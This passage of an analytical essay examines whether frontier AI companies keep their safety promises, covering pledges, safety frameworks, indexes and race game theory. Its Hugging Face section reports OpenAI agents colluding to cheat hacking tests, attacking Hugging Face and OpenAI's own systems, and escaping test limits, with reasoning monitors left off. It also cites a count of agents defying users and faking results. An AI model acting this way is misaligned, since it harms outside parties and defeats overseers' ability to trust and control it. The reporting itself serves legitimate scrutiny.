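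The 3% and the 5% are compatible, because one is a share of people and the other is a probability. Someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask for such probabilities, arguing that they treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain the field is. That is a fair criticism of the 5% figure, but a question that allows only one worry also hides people's second-greatest fear, even if it is extinction.

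Neither figure is strong evidence of what insiders at frontier companies think. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. They collected the answers in the summer of 2024, two years before the attack on Hugging Face, and only 7.6% of the people they invited started the survey. In another recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nine of the 272 experts worked at a frontier AI company.

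Interviews have come closer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading figures from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may have seen better evidence, or they may have picked up the idea from each other, as Cantrill would say. Seventeen interviewees also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for their own use, out of public view. If they are right, outsiders will depend even more on the companies' candour.

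### The missing survey

Nobody appears to have published an anonymous survey on whether frontier company staff trust their own leaders to handle AGI. The closest is a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report wrongdoing in the industry. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they might raise, what stops them from doing so and how companies respond. AIWI has promised a report but does not seem to have released one as of early December 2026.

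Even that report won't show whether Anthropic's staff have more confidence in Amodei than OpenAI's have in Altman, because AIWI does not plan to compare companies. In *AI Companies*, AIWI also published a few quotations from an earlier survey of insiders, but it did not say how many people took part.

Such surveys are hard to run. AIWI has to confirm that respondents really work at these companies without learning who they are, so it includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer. Companies sometimes object, too. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI received a cease-and-desist letter after it ran a campaign asking one company's employees about internal whistleblowing channels.

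Without a survey, outsiders have had to rely on impressions. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) quoted a co-author of a government-commissioned report who called the level of concern among workers "difficult to overstate". That may have been accurate, but it doesn't show whether a tenth of the staff were worried or half.

A survey of only 400 randomly chosen OpenAI employees would usually come within about five percentage points of the figure for the whole company, if they all answered. Getting them all to answer would be hard. Suppose 55% replied, as in the 2023 expert survey, and 30% of those said they distrusted their leaders. The true share among the people invited could be anywhere from 17% to 62%, depending on what the other 45% thought. A company could raise the response rate by surveying everyone itself during working hours, but the employees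 who distrust its leaders most would have the least reason to believe that their answers were anonymous.

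## What companies promised and what they did

Outsiders can judge whether a company kept a promise by looking at what it promised, what it did and how it explained any difference. This record shows how each company acted when a promise became hard to keep, so it addresses Kokotajlo's worry more directly than an opinion poll would.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

When OpenAI set up its superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem the team worked on, over four years. It disbanded the team ten months later. Days after that, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received what the company promised. Kahn relied on unnamed people who knew the team's work. According to Quartz's summary of the report, they said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's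 requests for the chips that train and run AI models, and that its share never came close to 20%. This matches Leike's complaint that his team was short of computing power, though some of Kahn's sources may have been Leike's colleagues.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got around 1–2%, less than promised, and on the oldest hardware.

How badly OpenAI fell short depends on what it had promised. One of Kahn's sources said the company never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Even if it meant 5% a year, the team got less than half of its share. The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI doubled its total over the next year (an invented figure), 5% of the old total would be 2.5% of the new one, slightly more than the team reportedly received. OpenAI may have planned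 to provide most of the computing power in later years, but then it disbanded the team.

When senators asked about the pledge in the summer of 2024, OpenAI replied that it had committed the 20% of computing power to AI safety. It did not accept that it had promised it to one team. A promise to support AI safety in general is much easier to keep, because a company can count almost any testing or filtering of its products as safety work. Without a breakdown of how the computing power was used, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it was keeping even the broader promise.

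If the reports are right, OpenAI failed to show restraint, because it kept the computing power for other work. It also reinterpreted the pledge, which makes it seem less candid whether or not the anonymous sources' numbers were right.

OpenAI gave a more useful number in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the company's new system for monitoring what models do during research uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Because it is clear what the 20% is measured against, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could check the figure.

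### Safety rules with exceptions for rivals

Safety frameworks were supposed to be firmer than press-release pledges because they specify in advance which findings should trigger which actions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what they would be.

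The framework also has an exception. If another company releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then it has to meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

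Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism as soon as it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. There is a reasonable case for the exception, because if anyone can already download a model that helps people attack power grids, restricting a second one protects fewer people. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the third is weak when the rival is careless enough, since almost any safeguards are "more protective" than none.

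OpenAI did not invoke the exception when it explained in September 2026 why it considered GPT-6 Astra safe to release. So far, the exception shows only that the company wanted the option of acting with less restraint.

Astra tested the "Critical" rule in practice. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached that level for cyberattacks, and it slowed Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this could be the first time a frontier AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

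OpenAI slowed its work on Astra but did not halt it. On 18 August, some training and testing was continuing under stricter security, while a significant number of other jobs remained on hold. The framework allows this if OpenAI itself has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can plausibly say that it kept the rule, but an outsider would struggle to say what would have broken it.

OpenAI missed one expectation it had set for itself. Its 2025 framework said that the company expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. But it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), eleven days after it had decided that Astra might already have reached that level. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, and released the model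 two days later.

### What became of Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contained the best-known promise in the industry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out capability levels and the protections each would require to keep risk acceptable.

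Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, dropping the commitment. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

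The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and risk reports with rules for external review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic kept this structure in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

Anthropic's reasons are serious, but they already applied in 2023, when it had rivals and no law restrained them. The promise was valuable because it did not depend on what those rivals did.

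Some people had understood it that way. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant granted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Another recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, and presenting it as a firmer commitment than anything Anthropic might have said about not advancing AI capabilities. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely now consider its commitments broken.

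That is a little too strong if it means that Anthropic trained a model it had promised not to train. None of these critics describes such a case. Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing the promise, which was more candid than quietly ignoring it. But the withdrawal casts doubt on the company's restraint, because a promise that a company can cancel when it becomes burdensome is only a forecast of what the company intends to do. Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks, so it still showed some restraint without the rule, but at its own discretion.

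### Grading the companies

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

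The index, published in July, is the most systematic recent comparison. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using public documents and a questionnaire it sent them. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows five of the nine companies and every area except current harms.

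| Company | Overall (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F | D |

The three leading companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which covers how they would keep control of far more capable systems. The reviewers called the industry's efforts in that area "entirely inadequate". This finding fits what Hubinger and Marks have said about the state of the science, and it mostly concerns what the companies are able to do.

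The Future of Life Institute also compared the grades with those in its previous edition, from December 2025. OpenAI fell from C+ to C. Anthropic had a C+ both times, although it had removed its pause commitment in between. The reviewers asked the company to restore the commitment, but a grade based on 37 indicators can easily stay the same when a company drops one promise, even the most important one.

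The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and its reviewers include some of the field's most worried scientists, so a less worried panel would probably have given higher marks. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns customers that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

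In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. Two years later, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani used a detailed scoring scheme based on these commitments to grade 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

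A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the scoring gives no credit for undisclosed security. Companies have good reasons not to reveal their defences to potential thieves. A high score can also overstate a company's security, since no scoring of public documents would have found the security holes that Saunders reported from inside OpenAI.

In the summer of 2026, the index gave OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment and ranked it first in that area, praising its broad testing. By 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents had been breaking the rules of their test environment for three weeks, and an internal team had already noticed some of it. The reviewers couldn't have known this, but they did advise OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before it used them widely, rather than afterwards.

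### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately cooperated to cheat during tests of their hacking ability, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of what it knew and when. The table compares that account with what the company had told the public.

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
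|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents breaking the rules during training | Nothing |
| 5–8 July | The security team opened an incident and made repairs, and testing resumed | Nothing |
| 16 July | OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent |
| 19–21 July | An alert led to an investigation, which linked OpenAI's models to the attack on 20 July | OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |
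| 28–29 July | The review continued | OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used four accounts on other services, and announced an outside review |
| 26 August | OpenAI finished its technical report | OpenAI published the report, including the warnings it had missed |

OpenAI was fairly candid once it understood what had happened. It told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of making the connection. Platformer pointed out that no rule required OpenAI to publish so much detail. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report within weeks, and it delivered one in just over five weeks.

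The first statement described the test environment as "highly isolated" and presented the incident as confined to one evaluation. It left out the most embarrassing fact, that agents had behaved in similar ways since May, which the public learned only in August. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July repairs had not grasped what the other team had seen, so the company may have given the public a false picture because warnings didn't reach the right people, not because it was concealing anything.

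The evidence on ability is worse. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and was already containing it before OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI's own alert came eight days after the attack began, and by then its agents had also attacked the company's internal systems.

OpenAI also concluded that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, in the version it was running by late August, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had not switched on any such monitoring for these tests. It said it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, such as large training runs and the agents its staff used every day. The failure is therefore easier to fix than the problem Saunders described to the Senate, but also harder to excuse, because it came less from the unsolved science of alignment than from where the company had chosen to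 apply methods it already had.

### What METR was allowed to examine

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI, working from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test was scored. In its first statement, OpenAI had said the agents were after the test's answers. Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, but the investigators found that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

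These conclusions are about the models. The review contains almost nothing about OpenAI's conduct, which was not among the seven questions that OpenAI and METR had agreed on. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, explains that the review did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well OpenAI had investigated or whether its planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded the misconduct in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and nearly all its data came from a single week in July. So nobody independent has confirmed OpenAI's claim that its monitoring would have caught the agents in time.

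OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, other than the general terms of the review. METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report points out. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, which it needed to search so many records. It acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It admits that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but stands by its findings.

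Commenters on LessWrong were less forgiving of *Brief independent investigation*. One argued that no other industry would call such a review independent, since the company under investigation could edit the result and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Others complained that the investigators could not run the model mainly responsible, which even OpenAI's own researchers could no longer access, and that they had to rely on an OpenAI model to read the records.

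The criticism of the terms is right, but the findings still have value. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and twice asked the team back after the team pointed out gaps in the data. A company that wanted a whitewash probably wouldn't have done that. The review is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but OpenAI's own confession is still the best evidence about whether it ran its tests responsibly.

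### What stopped and what carried on

After the attack, OpenAI paused experiments in which its most capable models could run code or reach the internet, then restarted them one by one under tighter security. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, tests, other research and work on customer products continued.

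OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, two days after publishing its report and less than six weeks after learning that its models were responsible. It said the delays came at "great cost" but gave no figure. It had put new security requirements in place by then, so the restart was consistent with what it had said it would do. OpenAI itself judged whether those requirements were strict enough.

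Still, OpenAI showed restraint without waiting for anyone else. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on shared safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. Anthropic had argued in February that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Six months later OpenAI, the company with the worse reputation, paused some of its work alone. But it did so after an international embarrassment, and for weeks rather than months, which is less than a promise to pause before anything goes wrong would require.

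The Astra delay also honoured what Altman and Brockman wrote in 2024 about letting safety push back a release. At first OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Semafor compared this to Anthropic's earlier decision to restrict the release of its Mythos model. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reported that OpenAI had also postponed an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, about a week before its planned release in July 2025. Altman said it needed more safety tests, which is a good reason to wait because a company can't recall a model people have already downloaded.

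These delays are probably the easier kind of restraint. A company that holds back a finished model for a few weeks loses some sales, but it also avoids the scandal that would follow if customers used the model to rob a bank. It can keep using the model for its own research in the meantime, unless it pauses that work too. Kokotajlo is most worried about that internal use, and there are fewer examples of companies holding it back, mainly OpenAI's pause of a few weeks in the summer of 2026 and the waits that Anthropic announced in November.

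OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to report finding evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during testing. METR has since counted 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count includes only incidents that METR could document, so a company that looks hard for such behaviour and publishes what it finds will appear more often than one that doesn't look.

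## Why competition could make careful companies cut corners

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because other developers would have carried on. Neither company said it had stopped caring about safety. Economists and AI researchers have built simple mathematical models of this kind of competition to work out when developers would risk a disaster they all want to avoid.

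### A race in which nobody wants a disaster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

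A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for an equilibrium of the kind Adler described when he left OpenAI, known as a Nash equilibrium. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins have now become riskier by the same tiny amount. The gain and the loss balance when

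s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives 1 or more. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike them more. They take more when µ is large, because then skill counts for more than cutting corners.

The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 1 and shows the probability of disaster.

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
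|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, and without that information it can't react. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because then only weak teams take big risks and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race.

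Nobody in this model is reckless or dishonest, yet two hostile teams have at least an even chance of causing a disaster when µ = 1. If AI companies are in a similar position, replacing their leaders would help less than Leike's complaints about OpenAI suggest. But the model leaves out customers, regulators and reputation, and each team chooses only once. It also assumes that every safety precaution slows a team down. That is sometimes realistic, since monitoring models takes computing power that a company could use to make them more capable.

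### One company's choice in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows the choice a single company faces. If the company is careful, it has a 40% chance of beating its only rival to AGI, and its AGI would have a 90% chance of being safe. If it hurries, its chance of winning rises to 60%, but its AGI's chance of being safe falls to 80%. The rival's AGI would have a 70% chance of being safe.

| | Careful | Hurrying |
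|---|---|---|
| Company builds safe AGI | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Rival builds safe AGI | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| Total if any safe AGI counts equally | **0.78** | 0.76 |
| Total if the rival's safe AGI counts half | 0.57 | **0.62** |

A company that only wants AGI to be safe, no matter who builds it, should be careful. But a company that values a rival's safe AGI at less than about 86% of its own should hurry, even though this makes a safe outcome slightly less likely for everyone. It doesn't need to hate its rival to fall below that threshold, since most businesses prefer their own success by a wider margin.

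The company's choice also depends on how safe it thinks its rival's AGI would be. If the rival's AGI would be safe only half the time, hurrying scores 0.68 and taking care scores 0.66, even for a company that doesn't mind who wins. Hurrying is the better choice whenever that chance is below 60%. A well-meaning company can therefore decide to hurry because it underestimates its rival's safety, which is why Coxon's remark about "excessive paranoia" of OpenAI and China matters.

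The example assumes that the company knows these probabilities and that the rival doesn't react. If the rival hurries too, both may end up with the same chances of winning as before, but with technology that is less safe.

### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the most capable team always wins when teams know their own capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), so a weaker competitor sometimes wins. They found that races are usually safer when rivals know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because some rivals learn that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile. The exception is a race in which a small lead almost guarantees victory.

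*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, the firms can sustain a safe pace, and racing at full speed regardless is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

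In one of the paper's examples from the middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. Slowing down reduces its earnings by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make a profit-maximizing firm race. Both firms would earn more if they both slowed down.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A firm that builds models in-house and reveals them only later can gain a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. This gives a commercial reason to worry about the internal use that Stix and colleagues studied. The 2013 result on information was the opposite, but Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the AI industry, where companies repeatedly decide how fast to move, so greater openness probably helps.

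*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they might as well race and "hope to be the one that wins". But if one firm can convince the others that it will go more slowly, they should slow down too.

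In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is less hopeful about restraint by a single company. In his model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. A common rule that suited all three would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and they barely respond to a small slowdown.

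The gap is so wide because a company racing alone needs a much larger reduction in risk to justify waiting. Labs acting together would accept another month's delay if it lowered the hazard, a running total of risk, by 0.0025. A racing company would need a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much. Most of that difference comes from the company's wish to take the commercial prize from its rivals, and a smaller part comes from ignoring the danger to those rivals.

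Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that companies would put half of their computing power into research. The results therefore can't confirm that AI is this dangerous or competition this fierce. They are more useful for comparing policies. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, but the companies would also race faster and lose part of the benefit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

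All these models assume that people calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead paired volunteers and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the players did not.

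In a later analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. There is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that being behind affects these choices. The effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Volunteers risking their own payoffs are also very different from executives risking everyone's lives. Still, the experiment gives some support to the idea that people cut corners because they see a competitor do it.

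### Why a near date weakens reputation

A company that breaks its promises may lose customers, staff and political goodwill for years. That threat is weaker if the company expects AGI to arrive early in that period.

Suppose breaking a promise gains a company 10 units now and costs it 3 units a year until AGI arrives. AGI has the same chance, p, of arriving in any given year, and the company pays the first 3 units only if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of the first year. The expected loss is then

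3(1 − p) + 3(1 − p)² + 3(1 − p)³ + … = 3(1 − p)/p

| Yearly chance of AGI | Even odds of AGI within | Expected loss | Does breaking the promise pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 24 years | About 102 | No |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 27 | No |
| 23% | 2.6 years | About 10 | Break-even |
| 50% | 1 year | 3 | Yes |

The first row corresponds to the LEAP panel's median date of 2050. How much reason a company has to protect its reputation depends on when its leaders *expect* AGI. A chief executive who wrongly believes that it is a year away has just as little reason to do so as one who is right.

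The calculation assumes that outsiders notice the broken promise, that the company cares as much about a loss in ten years as about one next year, and that its reputation becomes worthless once AGI arrives. The last assumption is doubtful, because a government deciding who may keep control of AGI might care a great deal about which companies had lied to it. At p = 0.5, a one-off penalty of more than 7 units when AGI arrives would make the company keep its word. But the 10-unit gain might also grow as AGI gets closer, since a few months' lead would be worth more.

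Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found that time has a similar effect in a race model. When the final prize is near, speed matters most. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, unsafe behaviour spreads unless the risk of a setback exceeds about 78%, even though developers would collectively do better playing safe once the risk exceeds 33%. When the prize is far away, the income from each round matters more, and so does the chance that an unsafe developer will be caught and lose that round's income.

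In the same model, cutting corners is best for the developers as a group when the risk is below 33%. That threshold may be reasonable for a setback that only costs them money, but it is a poor guide to a disaster that kills people outside the race.

### When customers, courts and regulators reward care

Competition can also push companies towards safety. A bank won't buy an AI agent that leaks its customers' account details, and a hospital has good reason to choose the more reliable of two models. A company that releases a dangerous product may have to pay damages or face new rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change what it rewards.

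*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this kind of discipline in its model. If outsiders discover that a developer ignored safety, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing in that round. Some alignment research probably also pays for itself, since customers want models that follow instructions.

This is a good reason to expect companies to be careful with products they sell, and it fits OpenAI's willingness to postpone releases. It is a much weaker reason for AI that a company uses only internally, because customers can't reject a product they have never seen. Stix and colleagues expect companies to have growing reasons to sell less of their best technology and keep it for their own research. Doing so would also let a company avoid some of its customers' scrutiny.

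Liability is also limited as a deterrent, because a court can't make a company pay more than it owns. Shareholders may therefore see little difference between a disaster that costs a trillion dollars and one that costs a hundred trillion, and if humans went extinct, no one would be left to sue. A company might still fear being blamed for a smaller accident, and its precautions against one could help prevent a larger one.

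Regulators can act before anything goes wrong and can bind every company at once, so no company has to worry about slowing down alone. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cautions that rules which stop a race to the bottom inside one country are hard to extend to others. Bueno de Mesquita also notes that companies may want common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would explain why chief executives call for regulation of a technology they are investing billions in, and they could be both sincere and self-interested in doing so.

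### The argument from less careful rivals

Many people who worry about AGI work on building it anyway, because they think someone worse would build it otherwise. Anthropic has put it in almost those words. In a passage that the forum commenter kouteiheika quotes, the company reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei makes the same case about authoritarian powers. The full argument needs several premises:

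1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not a careful company takes part.
2. The others would build it less carefully.
3. The careful company can reach the frontier and stay careful.
4. Its care reduces the danger by more than its presence adds to the race.
5. So the careful company should take part.

If one company stopped, such as Anthropic, others such as OpenAI and Google would almost certainly keep training models. But each company that continues for this reason gives the others the same reason to continue, and they might all stop if they could do so together. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, makes this point with simple game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building AGI whatever the other does, so an agreement to stop won't hold without enforcement. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to stop as long as the other stops too.

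The race is a stag hunt, in which each company prefers a joint halt to building alone, if an AGI disaster is likely enough and bad enough compared with the benefit of winning. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, its probability must exceed 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10% is enough. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so on that weighting they should each prefer a joint halt.

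The essay's weak point is that each side has to know the other has really stopped, and the signatories of Pacing the Frontier were asking for the tools that would show this. A leader might also value winning far more than the essay allows. One commenter observed that superintelligence could determine whether that leader dies of old age or lives more or less for ever. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the supposed race with China isn't a race and isn't worth running.

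Every company can believe that the others are less careful, but they can't all be right. Coxon's account of people at Anthropic suggests how easily people come to believe this. Companies do differ, though. The Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic far above xAI, so Anthropic could reasonably worry about xAI winning. The same argument would be much weaker against OpenAI, which did no worse than Anthropic on existential safety.

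A careful company may find it harder to stay careful at the frontier than to get there. *Anthropic*, a critical note on the company's founding statement, criticizes the statement for not discussing incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to go faster. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge lends some support to that criticism. But the company has also accepted losses. According to *Two Anthropics*, a business analysis updated in August 2026, its refusal to relax limits on military use led to a contract dispute with the government and a court fight. The refusal shows restraint under pressure, but it concerned what customers may do with the company's models rather than how fast the company improves them.

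Whether a careful newcomer helps overall depends on how its competitors react. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build AGI first, and each one's AGI would have a 70% chance of being safe. A third company joins with the same chance of being first, and its AGI would have a 90% chance of being safe.

| How the first two companies react | How often their AGI is safe | Overall chance of safe AGI |
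|---|---|---|
| They carry on as before | 70% | 77% |
| They hurry | 60% | 70% |
| They copy the newcomer's methods | 80% | 83% |

If the newcomer makes the other companies hurry enough to lose ten percentage points of safety, that cancels the benefit of its care, and any larger loss leaves the world less safe than it would have been without the newcomer. These numbers are also invented, but judging the argument requires some view of how the other companies would react.

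Even if every premise is true, the argument justifies going only as fast as a company needs to in order to stay at the frontier. That is why Mowshowitz's point about leading from second place is important.

### What the founding of Anthropic did

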